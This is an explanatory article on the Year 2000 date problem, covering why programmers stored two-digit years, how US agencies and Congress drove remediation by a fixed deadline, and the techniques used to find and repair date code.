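# Y2K remediation: how programmers were mobilized to repair the world's date code by a fixed deadline

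## The date fault and its fixed deadline

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K problem, was the risk that software storing years as two digits would read 2000 as 1900 or reject it. (David Eddy, a Massachusetts programmer, coined the abbreviation in a June 1995 email, using Y for year and 2K for two thousand.) In the late 1990s, governments and companies around the world searched their systems for the fault, repaired or replaced what they found, and tested the results. This work, called remediation, had to be finished before the rollover, the change from 31 December 1999 to 1 January 2000. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that Americans spent about $100 billion on it. Few serious failures followed, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was the reason.

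A typical business program stored 28 May 1999 as 052899. Programmers left the "19" out of the file and assumed it, much as people once filled in two digits after the "19" printed on a blank check.

### Three small failures

A program finds the term of a loan by subtracting the year it was made from the year it is due. For a loan made in 1998 and due in 2003, four-digit years give 2003 − 1998 = 5, but two-digit years give 03 − 98 = −95. The two-digit answer is wrong by exactly 100 years whenever the two years fall on opposite sides of the rollover. When both years fall on the same side, the answer is still correct, as in 05 − 03 = 2.

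The effect of the bad subtraction depends on the rest of the code. A negative term may stop the program. If the program has no room for a minus sign, it may store 95 and calculate interest for 95 years. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the Senate committee's report of February 1999, gives a similar example, in which the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005 are calculated as 93.

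Age calculations go wrong in the same way, and the errors can be harder to catch. Someone born in 1935 turns 65 in 2000, but a program using two-digit years calculates 00 − 35 = −35, and if the minus sign is dropped, the pension office's records show a claimant aged 35. A clerk would probably query a loan of ninety-five years but might not notice a wrong age that looks ordinary. The committee worried that such errors might go undetected for months, leaving users to correct a backlog of mistakes while they were still looking for the cause.

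Sorting by two-digit year fails because 00 is smaller than 99. If payments from 1997 to 2001 are sorted in ascending order, the list runs 00, 01, 97, 98, 99, with the newest records at the top as if they were the oldest. This is a nuisance on a printed report, but a program that deletes the oldest records to free space will delete the newest ones instead. The same flaw appeared in credit card processing well before the rollover, when a terminal that compared an expiry year of 00 with a current year of 98 treated the card as almost a century out of date.

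The year 2000 also posed a leap-year problem. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. A computer that read 00 as 1900 might therefore reject 29 February 2000 and, as a 1999 essay in The New York Review of Books pointed out, 31 December, the 366th day of the year. Four-digit years did not prevent mistakes in the leap-year rule itself. A programmer who remembered the exception for centuries but forgot that years divisible by 400 are leap years would still get 2000 wrong, though one who knew only that every fourth year is a leap year would get it right by luck.

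### Why two digits, and why for so long

Storage was expensive. Businesses first fed data to machines on punched cards with eighty columns, one character to a column, so writing "19" used two columns that could have held other data. Memory was even more expensive. The Senate committee put the core memory of the IBM 7094, a large computer of the early 1960s, at around $1 per byte, the space one character takes. Invention & Technology's historical essay *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) gives a rough estimate of the saving. Writing 05/28/1999 as 052899 removes four of the ten characters, two of them from the year. Dates may have filled 3 percent of all stored data, so leaving out the century saved roughly 1 percent of the space. In 1963 a megabyte of disk storage cost about $175 a month to lease, compared with less than ten cents in 1999.

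Storing years as two digits saved only one percent and left a fault in the payroll, but the saving came every month for years. The New York Review of Books cites an economist who held that two digits would have been the rational choice in the 1950s even with perfect foresight, because the early savings compounded. That argument is persuasive for the 1950s but weakens as the price of storage falls, and by the early 1980s the price was close to its modern level. Programmers were still writing new programs with two-digit years well into the 1990s.

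One reason is that programmers expected their work to be replaced. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written programs in the 1960s and 1970s and been proud of the space he saved by leaving the 19 out of years. In 1998 he recalled that it had never occurred to him or his colleagues that the programs would last more than a few years, so they had documented them very poorly. The hardware changed quickly, but the programs often stayed in use because working code is valuable and rewriting it introduces new errors.

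Competition between manufacturers also helped to entrench the two-digit year. IBM's System/360 mainframes, announced in 1964, had room for four-digit years. Honeywell, a rival, was selling a cheaper machine that could run programs written for IBM's older 1401. According to Invention & Technology, IBM responded by making the System/360 imitate the 1401 as well. Customers kept their old programs, which used two-digit years.

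Many of those customers wrote in COBOL, a business programming language dating from around 1960. A COBOL programmer declares each item of data with a "picture" in which every 9 stands for one digit, so a year can be declared as 99 or 9999. Elders of the Mormon Church, who needed earlier centuries for their genealogical records, chose four digits. Almost everyone else chose two, and the Pentagon required it.

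Once a file stored years as two digits, changing it was awkward. If a record began with a six-digit date, for example, the customer's name might start in position 7. Widening the year to four digits would move the name to position 9, and every program that read the file, including those belonging to other departments or companies, would then look for the name in the wrong place. New software could have used four-digit years internally and converted them when exchanging data with older systems, but this cost extra, so most of it used the old format.

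This left many legacy systems, which were old but still in daily use, and often poorly documented and written in a language few new programmers learn. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department report, observed that very few systems were entirely free of code or records from the 1970s and 1980s, because developers had built each new version by modifying the last. One line that nobody had touched in decades could stop a system. The owners of some programs no longer had the source code, the readable text that a programmer edits. Kendall (1985) pointed this out fifteen years before the rollover in *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a message to an early internet discussion group.

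Embedded systems, the processors built into equipment such as elevators, medical devices and plant controllers, posed a separate problem. Many keep no calendar. A car's computer, for example, counts miles or hours of running. The ones at risk hold a full date and subtract one reading from another to measure an interval, such as the flow through a pump or the gap between two trains. If such a device takes its first reading in 99 and its second in 00, the interval comes out negative or enormous. Switching the device off at midnight avoids the error because both later readings then fall in the same century. Jeanne Sheldon, who led Y2K compliance for Microsoft's Office software, told The New York Review of Books that an assembly line stalled by this fault would need only to be turned off and on again. The main difficulty was finding the chips beforehand, since engineers could seldom reach them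 easily and often had no record of what was inside.

### One deadline, many dates of failure

Software projects usually run late, with little harm done. Lotus was late with a new version of Notes at about the same time as Microsoft was late with Office, and customers waited for both. But nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, so programmers who spoke to The New York Review of Books thought they would have to work less like a book publisher and more like a television newsroom with a broadcast every evening, fixing what was urgent and leaving the refinements.

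The final deadline was fixed at the start of 2000, but many programs had to process dates in 2000 long before then. A program that handles dates up to *n* years ahead first has to process dates in 2000 in the year 2000 − *n*.

| How far ahead the program looks | Example | First meets 2000 in |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | Mortgage repayments | 1970 |
| 5 years | Five-year forecast | 1995 |
| 4 years | College records for the class of 2000 | 1996 |
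| 330 days | Airline bookings | February 1999 |
| 6 months | Half-year forecast | July 1999 |
| 3 months | Quarterly forecast | October 1999 |

Date failures were spread over decades. Lou Marcoccio, research director at the consulting firm Gartner Group, told the Senate committee in October 1998 that banks had hit failures with thirty-year mortgages in 1970; his testimony appears in the hearing record, *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). Credit cards ran into the problem in the mid-1990s. In 1996 Visa, unsure how its network would cope, told member banks to issue no card expiring after December 1999. It lifted the ban late in 1997, once it trusted its repairs. Other failures would come after the rollover, when a company first closed a quarter or a year dated 00. Embedded systems were the exception, since most of the faulty ones would fail at midnight on the rollover or never.

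Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) reported Gartner's April 1999 forecast that 25 percent of all Y2K errors would occur in 1999, mostly in the second half, 55 percent in 2000 and 15 percent in 2001. Gartner expected only about 10 percent in the two weeks after 1 January 2000, a share that must be part of the 55 percent, since the total would otherwise exceed 100. In May, Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999) quoted another Gartner executive who lowered the two-week figure to 8 percent. Late in the year, Computerworld's *y2k effects last throughout 2000* (1999) reported that Marcoccio expected 25 percent in the fourth quarter alone.

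Gartner's forecast deserves some suspicion, because its figure stayed at 25 percent when the period it covered shrank from a year to a quarter, and because Gartner sold advice on Y2K. But Brown and Campbell also expected problems to rise steeply in the last quarter of 1999 and continue throughout 2000, though they put the peak at the rollover itself. They added that the early errors tended to affect forecasting and scheduling, which an organization can often do without for a few days.

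Surveys confirm that failures had begun well before 2000. Among 128 large American companies questioned by the consulting firm Cap Gemini, 7 percent had met a Y2K problem by December 1997 and 37 percent by March 1998. ESJ's *Survey* (1999) put the figure at 72 percent by June 1999. These figures count every firm that had ever had a failure, so within any fixed group they could only rise, and they are a poor measure of how bad the failures were. They do show that most large firms had some practice at repairing the fault before New Year's Eve 1999. It also helped repair staff that the failures were spread out, because they could handle a thousand small errors over two years as routine maintenance but could be overwhelmed by the same number in one night.

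Predictions in the mid-1990s had been far more alarming. Government Technology, a magazine for public officials, reported analysts' estimates that 20 percent of business applications would fail on date calculations in 1995, and more than 90 percent by 1999 if nobody corrected them.

### From early warnings to the Senate

Bob Bemer, an American computer scientist, noticed the fault in 1958 while working on genealogical software. According to Time's chronology, he and 47 colleagues lobbied for a four-digit year from 1960, but in 1967 the National Bureau of Standards, under pressure from the Pentagon, chose two digits. Time's *The History and the Hype* lists a 1971 article by Bemer as the earliest published warning. The warning was easy to miss, because the article, *What's the Date?* in the Honeywell Computer Journal, is mostly about whether the year, month or day should come first. In a single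 note, Bemer observes that a new American standard allowed the year to shrink to two digits or even one, and advises "extreme caution" where machines would process the result. The note does not mention the year 2000. Bemer tried again in 1979 in Interface Age, a magazine with a much wider readership, but was met with derision. He retired in 1982. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, had raised the problem in 1977 as a new employee at IBM, and his managers told him to relax because it was twenty-three years away. In September 1993 he published "Doomsday 2000", a three-page article in the trade newspaper Computerworld about what simple date calculations would do, and this time the warning spread.

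Politicians took up the problem in 1996. De Jager testified before Congress, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study from Congress's research service. On 31 July Moynihan wrote to President Clinton, asking him to put a presidential aide in charge and to have every federal agency ready by 1 January 1999, which would leave a year for testing. Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in early 1998, and the Senate set up its special committee that April. When the committee met on 7 October 1998, its chairman, Robert Bennett, cited polls in which only 30 percent of Americans had heard of the problem. Marcoccio then told the senators that a mid-size company or agency needed thirty months on average to repair its mission-critical systems, those it needed to do its essential work. To finish before the rollover, such an organization had to start by July 1997.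 By the time of the hearing, fifteen months remained, and 23 percent of companies and government agencies worldwide had not begun, according to Gartner's survey.

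## Choosing what to fix and keeping to the date

Many organizations that began in 1997 or 1998 did not have time to repair everything, so they had to decide what could wait. Federal agencies relied heavily on advice from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's September 1997 guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, divides the work into five phases.

| Phase | Starts from | Produces |
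|---|---|---|
| Awareness | A rough estimate of what date failures would do to the agency | Written backing from the agency's leaders, a program manager and office, a strategy |
| Assessment | The strategy, and staff who know each part of the agency's business | An inventory of systems, a ranking, a schedule, plans for testing and for failure |
| Renovation | The ranked list | Repaired, replaced or retired systems, and a record of every change |
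| Validation | The changed systems and the test plans | Tested systems, with the errors that crept in during repair corrected |
| Implementation | The tested systems | Systems in daily use, sometimes with the old version running alongside |

When the guide appeared, GAO wanted agencies to be finishing assessment and starting renovation. Renovation had to end by mid-1998, which gave programmers about nine months to change the code. GAO expected validation to last more than a year and use over half of the money and staff, because agencies had to test each repaired program and then test how it worked with scores of other programs, databases and machines that had also changed. The last tests, on real operational data, had to be finished by fall 1999. GAO estimated that formal testing catches 80 to 90 percent of software errors, so agencies needed the final months of the year to correct the rest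 as they appeared in use.

The schedule was already slipping at the end of August 1997, when only 12 of the 24 major departments and agencies had completed their assessments. The other 12 accounted for about 70 percent of the expected federal cost. GAO also doubted that agencies could manage a project of this size. Few federal offices rated above the lowest level of the Capability Maturity Model, a scale of how well organizations manage software work, and GAO conceded that there might not be time for them to improve their ratings.

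### Triage

Organizations used triage to decide which systems to repair, replace, retire or leave, based on each system's importance and the time available. They began with an inventory. For each system, staff recorded which part of the business depended on it, what language and machines it used, which other systems exchanged data with it, who owned it and whether the source code still existed. *The Year 2000 Problem* (Smith, Müller and Tilley, 1997), a report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, estimated that even a high-level inventory would take three to six months. Interviews for the report suggested that some organizations had lost access to as much as 20 percent of their source code and would have to rebuild or replace those programs.

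The next step was to decide which systems were mission-critical. GAO applied the label broadly, to any system that supports a core business activity or process. Agencies had to convert or replace these systems, were advised to do the same for those supporting other important functions, and could leave marginal ones until later. Smith and colleagues advised converting every mission-critical system that was not due for immediate replacement, whatever the cost, and letting systems of low importance fail if resources ran out. The systems in between required the most judgment. Managers had to weigh their business value against cost, difficulty and the time remaining, and revisit the decision as the work progressed.

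No single criterion is enough, as an invented example shows. A small agency pays pensions and issues one-year work permits. Its one repair team starts on 1 January 1998 and can work on only one system at a time.

| System | First failure | Time to repair and test | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forecast, looking 18 months ahead | July 1998 | 5 months | Staff use a spreadsheet |
| Work permits | January 1999 | 8 months | Applicants cannot work legally |
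| Pension payments | January 2000 | 14 months | Pensioners go unpaid |
| Training records | January 2000 | 4 months | Staff keep a paper list |

The four repairs need 31 months of work, and only 24 months remain. If the team orders them by failure date alone, it starts with the forecast, finishes the permits a month late and finishes the pensions at the end of March 2000, three months late. If it orders them by consequence alone, it starts with the pensions and finishes the permits ten months late.

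The agency has to repair permits first, from January to August 1998, and then pensions, from September 1998 to October 1999. Both are ready before they would fail, but the two months left are too short to repair either of the other systems. The agency therefore buys a commercial forecasting package and uses a spreadsheet until it arrives. It will repair the training records system only if it fails, a policy known as fix on failure. If nobody would miss the training records, it can retire the system instead.

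The repair times in this example are exact, but in practice they were guesses, and often bad ones. One specialist interviewed by Smith and colleagues had offered organizations a free analysis of a million lines of their code. Every time, the number of faulty lines was several orders of magnitude higher than the chief information officer had estimated.

Many organizations also had no list of systems to rank. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. His remark appears in GAO's review of the effort's lessons, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). In January 1998, with less than two years left, the Federal Aviation Administration still had an incomplete inventory of its mission-critical systems and no schedule for repairing them. The Defense Department identified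 its mission-critical systems by tracing how information flowed during its main missions, a technique it called thin line systems analysis.

In its final report, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that organizations might still need to repair the less critical systems they had put off during triage, and to replace temporary patches with permanent fixes.

### Who held agencies to the date

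The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, required agencies to report their progress every quarter, starting on 15 May 1997. The first reports showed that 21 percent of mission-critical systems were ready. After the second round, OMB sorted the 24 agencies into three tiers: 4 had shown too little evidence of progress, 12 had made some progress but left OMB with concerns, and 8 appeared to be on course. In mid-1998 it began requiring monthly reports from the two weaker tiers.

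Early in 1998, OMB also moved up its own deadlines, from December to September 1998 for finishing renovation and from November to March 1999 for finishing implementation. Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March deadline, but the other 11 still had nine months to catch up, instead of the few weeks they would have had after the original November deadline.

Congress applied public pressure. Its committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K within four years. Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, began grading agencies on report cards in 1996. The Department of Energy later acknowledged that such visible measures had caught its senior managers' attention. Horn gave the government a B+ on the final report card, late in 1999.

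Senator Bennett wrote to Clinton in November 1997 to complain of a lack of national leadership and to suggest a Y2K "czar", according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The President's Council followed in February 1998. Koskinen, whose only job was Y2K, met the heads of selected agencies every month. Clinton told all agency heads to give the problem the highest priority, though some didn't act until summer. In August 1998, the Secretary of Defense directed his department's leaders to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and the department later called this directive the turning point.

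Each agency had ranked only its own systems, and nobody had compared priorities across the government. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, published in April 1998, recommended that the Council do so. OMB responded on 26 March 1999, nine months before the rollover, with a list of 42 high-impact programs, which soon grew to 43. They included food stamps, Medicare health insurance and federal electric power. States administered ten of them. For each program, a lead agency had to bring together everyone involved, including other agencies, states and contractors, and show publicly before 30 September that the program worked from end to end. This test came late, but it was better than counting systems, because a pensioner gets paid only if every system between the agency and the bank works.

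In the last year, keeping to the date also meant stopping other work. In May 1999 OMB told agencies to limit new regulations and computer changes that could undo their repairs, and by November many agencies had frozen their systems until well into the new year. The Council considered moving the New Year federal holiday from Friday 31 December to Monday 3 January, but decided against it because programmers would have had to change many systems to recognize the new holiday.

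### What the readiness figures measured

The share of federal mission-critical systems that agencies reported as ready rose from 79 percent in February 1999 to 93 percent in May, 99 percent in November and 99.9 percent in December. An agency could raise its percentage without repairing anything by reclassifying an unfinished system as not mission-critical.

OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), issued in June with data from May, counted 6,190 mission-critical systems, of which 5,780 were ready and 410 were not. In February, 1,354 had not been ready. If those were 21 percent of the total, the list had about 6,450 systems in February and shrank by about 260 in three months. Agencies may have retired some systems, which is a legitimate way to deal with them, and relabelled others as not mission-critical, but the totals alone don't show how many of each.

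Even if agencies had relabelled all 260, most of the improvement would remain. If the total had stayed at its February level, the 5,780 ready systems would have been 90 percent of it instead of 93. The shrinking list accounts for about 3 of the 14 percentage points gained, or at most 6 if February's 79 percent was rounded. This calculation covers only one quarter, so it would miss any relabelling before February.

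The percentages also made progress look better than it was because they included systems that had never needed repair. Of the 4,068 that did, agencies had finished 76 percent in February and 92 percent in May. Progress was uneven across agencies, and the Defense Department had 264 of the 410 unfinished systems. Of those 410, agencies were still repairing 336, replacing 43 and retiring 31.

Agencies reported their own progress, which is an obvious weakness, but there were some checks. OMB required each agency to have a plan for independent verification, and the Defense Department's inspector general and military auditors issued more than 200 reports on the department's progress. Some checks were probably stricter than others, and even an accurate percentage of systems fixed did not show whether a whole program would work.

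By autumn, system repairs were far ahead of testing with outside partners. Dorobek's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* reported that 99 percent of mission-critical systems were ready but that, as of 15 October, agencies had completed testing with outside partners for only 17 of the 43 high-impact programs. The deadline for demonstrating that all 43 worked had passed two weeks earlier. Koskinen said that fewer than ten mission-critical systems still needed repair. There were some 6,000 in total, so more than 99.8 percent were already repaired. The 99.9 percent that Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) reported in December therefore represented little further progress on systems, and the important work in those last weeks was on the links between them.

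### Plans for failure

Contingency plans set out how an organization would keep working without a system, for instance by processing claims by hand or paying a contractor to do it. Smith and colleagues wanted such a plan for every system that an organization chose not to convert. GAO wanted plans for mission-critical systems too, because a repair might be faulty or an outside partner might send bad data or no data.

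In March 1998 OMB told agencies to plan for the failure of all their core business functions, not only of particular computers. In May 1999 it ordered every agency to submit its plans by 15 June, no matter how ready its systems were. Some agencies considered sending beneficiaries and contractors their January payments in December 1999, but the administration decided this was unnecessary because it judged the agencies' systems and other plans good enough.

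A contingency plan could help even after a system had been repaired, as one failure at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge facility shows. After the rollover, part of a system that tracked nuclear material began labeling its files with four-digit years, but the software that transferred the files was still written for two-digit years. A test transfer failed. Staff followed their contingency plan and moved the data on magnetic tape until programmers corrected the mismatch shortly afterward.

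Fix on failure could be sensible for the training records in the example above, where a paper list would do. In November 1999 Koskinen said that organizations applying it to everything were the most likely to suffer significant failures, because they would have neither prepared their systems nor planned how to work without them. He was also concerned about local government, where a survey on 1 October had found only half of the country's 2,700 emergency call centers ready.

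### Two laws for the private sector

OMB could demand reports from agencies but not from private companies, which were reluctant to volunteer them. In March 1998 their official filings contained disappointingly little about Y2K, and the Senate committee's predecessor heard in private that many corporations would rather pay a fine to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, than see their share price fall. Companies also feared lawsuits over anything they said about whether a product was ready, and some worried that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law. As a result, several companies might each test the same device when one could have shared its results with the others.

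Congress responded in October 1998 with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, Public Law 105-271, which gave companies limited legal protection when they shared information about Y2K. According to GAO's review of lessons, several large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and electric power industry leaders began holding regional conferences on embedded chips, testing and contingency plans. The act did not end the secrecy, and the Senate committee still complained in its 1999 report of bare-bones disclosure and industry surveys whose results it could not see.

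A second law, the *Y2K Act* (1999), Public Law 106-37, dealt with lawsuits over the failures themselves. It took effect on 20 July 1999 and covered suits filed after 1 January of that year. Anyone who wanted damages first had to send a written notice describing the defect. The recipient had 30 days to reply and, if it proposed a remedy, another 60 to carry it out. Outside contract cases, a defendant generally paid only for its own share of the fault. The act capped punitive damages at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less, when the defendant was an individual of modest means or a business with fewer than 50 full-time employees. It also restricted class actions. It did not apply to claims for injury or death.

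Congress passed the act partly because it found that fear of liability was leading people and firms with technical expertise to avoid Y2K repair projects. If so, the act came too late to help much. It became law less than six months before the deadline, when federal agencies had already reported 93 percent of their mission-critical systems ready.

Y2K led to far fewer lawsuits than expected. Some legal experts had put the possible cost at $1 trillion, according to Nextgov's *GAO finds few Y2K-related lawsuits* (2000). GAO's *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000) identified 95 cases that raised Y2K issues. Plaintiffs had filed 53 of them too early for the act to apply, and only 18 of the other 42 invoked it. GAO warned that it might have missed some cases, and it could not count disputes settled after a notice, so the act may have kept some disputes out of court. But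 94 of the 95 cases dated from before 2000, which suggests a simpler explanation, that there were few failures to sue over. In most of the 18 cases that invoked the act, the plaintiff wanted a manufacturer to pay for replacing or upgrading a product to handle the new year.

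## How the code was repaired and tested

Suppose an insurer's program cancels a policy once its expiry year has passed. In simplified COBOL, the check might look like this:

```
05  TODAY-YEAR     PIC 99.
05  EXPIRY-YEAR    PIC 99.

IF EXPIRY-YEAR < TODAY-YEAR
    PERFORM CANCEL-POLICY
END-IF
```

In 1999, a program that used two-digit years would cancel an insurance policy running until 2001, because the expiry year, 01, is less than 99. Programmers could fix this by storing the full year, working out the century by a rule, moving every date back 28 years, or packing the century into the existing space. With each repair, the expiry year no longer tests as earlier than the current year, so the policy stays in force, but the repairs require changes in different places.

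| Repair | Comparison after repair | Program code | Stored files | Screens, reports and interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | 2001 < 1999 | Wider date fields, little new logic | Convert every record | Widen every year shown or sent |
| Windowing | 2001 < 1999 | New logic wherever the program uses a year | No change | Usually no change, but partners must know the pivot year |
| 28-year shift | 73 < 71 | Little or no change | Subtract 28 from every year | Add 28 on the way out, subtract 28 on the way in |
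| Compression | 2001 < 1999 | New logic to pack and unpack dates | Convert some or all records | Unpack every date shown or sent |

### Date expansion

For date expansion, the programmer changes PIC 99 to PIC 9999 in both declarations and leaves the comparison unchanged. Smith and colleagues considered this the most complete repair and also the most expensive, because most of the work lies outside the program. A programmer has to write a conversion program that adds two digits to every record in the policy file. Every other program that uses the file needs the new layout, even if it doesn't use the date. Programmers also have to find years written into the code as constants, such as 97, and make room for four-digit years on screens and printed forms. The wider records take up more disk space and may slow processing. Organizations usually left their archives unconverted.

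Most organizations could not convert everything at once, so they used bridge programs, which translated records so that programs with four-digit years could exchange data with those that still used two. Dropping the century from a year was easy, but adding it required a rule for choosing between 19 and 20, so even expansion projects often relied on windowing.

Expansion fails when programmers overlook something, such as one program that still expects the old layout. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal in May 1998, rated expansion the riskiest choice so close to the deadline because of such omissions. For organizations that had large applications and had not yet begun repairs, it recommended expansion only where nothing else would work.

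### Windowing

Windowing leaves the stored data alone and adds a rule that assigns each two-digit year to a century. If *y* is the two-digit year and *p* is the pivot year, the rule is:

- full year = 1900 + *y*, if *y* ≥ *p*
- full year = 2000 + *y*, if *y* < *p*

With a pivot of 30, the program covers the hundred years from 1930 to 2029. The repair to the insurer's program begins as follows:

```
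IF EXPIRY-YEAR < 30
    COMPUTE EXPIRY-FULL = 2000 + EXPIRY-YEAR
ELSE
    COMPUTE EXPIRY-FULL = 1900 + EXPIRY-YEAR
END-IF
```

The program converts today's year in the same way and then compares the two full years. *Validating Year 2000 Compliance* (van Deursen, Klint and Sellink, 1997), a report for the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, includes a shorter version among its fragments of working business code. If both two-digit years fall on the same side of the pivot, this version compares them as usual; otherwise, it reverses the answer.

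Windowing leaves the files as they are, so programmers can repair one program at a time. IBM tried to reduce the work further with a method described in the patent *Compiler-assisted or interpreter-assisted windowing solution to the year 2000 problem* (Carter, Elderon and colleagues, 2001). The programmer marks each date field in the declarations, and the compiler adds the windowing logic when it translates the source code into a form the machine can run.

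Without such help, programmers have to find every place where the code uses a year, including arithmetic that does not look like a comparison. One fragment in van Deursen and colleagues' collection subtracts a month from a date. For January 2000, it sets the month to 12 and subtracts 1 from the year, 00. The year field cannot store a minus sign, so -1 becomes 01, and the program gives December 2001 instead of December 1999.

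Windowing also fails when the data span more than a hundred years. With a pivot of 30, someone born in 1928 has a stored birth year of 28, which the program reads as 2028. In 2000 it calculates that person's age as −28 instead of 72. Lowering the pivot to 20 corrects the birth year but makes the program read a bond's maturity year of 2028 as 1928. No pivot works for a field that has to hold both years. An IBM COBOL manual gives the example of a company calculating how long someone has been a customer when the answer may exceed a century. Windowing also requires programmers to change the sorting routines.

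Two correctly windowed systems can also disagree. Suppose a pension fund uses a pivot of 30, its bank uses 50, and the fund sends the bank a record containing the year 40. The fund means 1940, because it places years from 30 up in the 1900s, but the bank reads 2040, because it places years below 50 in the 2000s. Each system may pass all its own tests, and the error appears only when they exchange data. Within one organization, programmers could put the pivot in a shared file of definitions that every program used, but with outside partners they had to agree on a pivot or convert the dates as data passed between systems.

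Even the pivot year could cause trouble. Smith and colleagues described a system that assigned years below 70 to the 2000s and years above 70 to the 1900s. They did not say how it treated 70 itself, although its earliest dates were in 1970.

A fixed pivot eventually expires, so some programmers used a sliding one that moves forward with the calendar. If the window begins in year *w*, a single formula covers both kinds:

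full year = *w* + ((*y* − *w*) mod 100)

Here "mod 100" means the remainder, from 0 to 99, after division by 100. With a fixed pivot, *w* is always 1900 + *p*. With a sliding window, *w* is the current year minus a constant. If the constant is 70, then in 2000 the window runs from 1930 to 2029, and in 2010 it runs from 1940 to 2039. A sliding window suits records kept only briefly. In a permanent file, however, the same stored 35 means 1935 when read in the year 2000 and 2035 when read in 2010.

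### Moving dates back 28 years

The days of the week fall on the same dates every 28 years as long as every fourth year is a leap year, which holds from 1901 to 2099. Twenty-eight years contain 28 × 365 + 7 = 10,227 days, or exactly 1,461 weeks. *Date Compression and Year 2000 Challenges*, also in Dr. Dobb's Journal, gives the example of 4 July, a Saturday in both 1998 and 2026. A computer running in 2000 can therefore behave as if the year were 1972, which was also a leap year, and still get weekends and 29 February right.

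This repair, called encapsulation, was attractive when nobody understood the code or the source was missing. *Apparatus and method for processing year-date data in computer systems* (Brown, 1998) describes a patented version in which the operator sets the system clock back and subtracts the same number of years from the stored dates, leaving the program unchanged. The insurer's program then compares 73 with 71 and correctly keeps the policy.

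Every date that enters or leaves the system needs an adjustment, and a report that the programmers miss will show the year 1972. Encapsulation also breaks any rule tied to a particular year. Code that applies a new tax rate when the year is greater than 97 will stop applying it once the clock reads 72. Easter does not follow the 28-year cycle. It fell on 2 April in 1972 and 23 April in 2000. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) classed encapsulation as a kind of windowing, which is consistent with the arithmetic, since shifted years from 00 to 99 stand for 1928 to 2027, the same range as a pivot of 28.

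Compression also keeps date fields at their old width. For example, a program can store two decimal digits in the space of one character, or replace the month and day with a day number from 1 to 366 and use the freed position for the century. Any program that handles these dates must use the same encoding, and if the new scheme also changes how older dates are stored, all the programs that share the file must be switched at the same time. IBM's planning guide, quoted by van Deursen and colleagues, called compression the least desirable approach.

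### Why windowing prevailed

By mid-1997, large organizations already seemed to prefer windowing. Van Deursen and colleagues described a common approach, based partly on presentations by Shell and the airline KLM, in which programmers only checked four-digit systems, windowed the two-digit ones, and left the date formats in interfaces unchanged. They cautioned that no published evidence yet showed how widespread this approach was. They also quoted a 1997 handbook that called expansion the preferred method but said that very few organizations, if any, were using it, because they did not think they could finish in time.

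Two years later, ESJ described the same pressure at the interfaces between systems. Project teams had at first thought full expansion was far better, but they switched to windowing as time ran out. Windowing was reasonable for a program that its owner expected to replace within a few years, although programmers had made the same assumption when they originally left the century out of dates.

### Finding the dates

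Whichever repair they chose, programmers first had to find the dates. COBOL has no data type for dates, so a field declared as PIC 9(06) may hold a date, a price or a part number. Smith and colleagues reported that some applications contained 40 to 50 date formats and that as much as 10 percent of the source code often needed changing.

Scanning tools usually started by searching the source code for names such as YEAR, MDY or JULIAN, constants such as 19, and calls to the system clock. Programmers called these first finds seeds. Some tools gave each seed a confidence level, since a field named YEAR is more likely to hold a date than one named BEGIN. Staff then added local rules, because in a banking program, for example, CURR might mean "currency" instead of "current date".

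The tool then traced data from one field to another. If the code copies YEAR into a temporary field called TEMP, and TEMP into a field called ANV, then ANV probably holds a year, even though its name doesn't suggest one. But programmers often reused temporary fields. If the code later copies a count of parts into TEMP and from there into PART-COUNT, a crude tool will label PART-COUNT a date too. Refine/2000, a tool from the California company Reasoning Systems, avoided this by working out which statements the value of YEAR could affect, a technique called program slicing.

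The tools missed dates for several reasons. A programmer might have chosen a misleading name, or the original names might have been lost with the source code. COBOL also lets a programmer give the same memory two names, so a harmless-looking field can contain the year under another name. Other code did not match the expected patterns. One fragment in van Deursen and colleagues' collection tests for a leap year by checking whether the year is 92 or 96, so a scanner searching for division by four would not find it. A tool could miss fewer dates by flagging anything faintly suspicious, but staff would have to check many more false alarms.

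No tool could identify exactly the lines that needed repair in every program. Van Deursen and colleagues gave the example of a program that runs one routine and then adds 1900 to a two-digit year. The addition needs repair only if the routine finishes, because otherwise the program never reaches it, and no method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish. Business code is rarely this awkward, and they thought tools might handle up to 99 percent of cases in practice, though they did not present this as a measured figure. If 100,000 lines in a million-line system needed changing, a tool with 99 percent coverage would still leave 1,000 for people to find.

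In *Reflection on Y2K*, Young (2000) drew on most of three years managing Y2K projects and on comments from colleagues at several companies. Young found that the heavily advertised tools usually fell somewhat short of expectations and left staff with more manual work than they had planned.

### Conversion factories

Service companies organized repair as a production line, often called a factory, in which systems from many customers passed through the same steps. Staff first divided a customer's programs into clusters with few links between them, so that teams could work in parallel. They then used tools for the repetitive work and assigned the doubtful cases to specialists.

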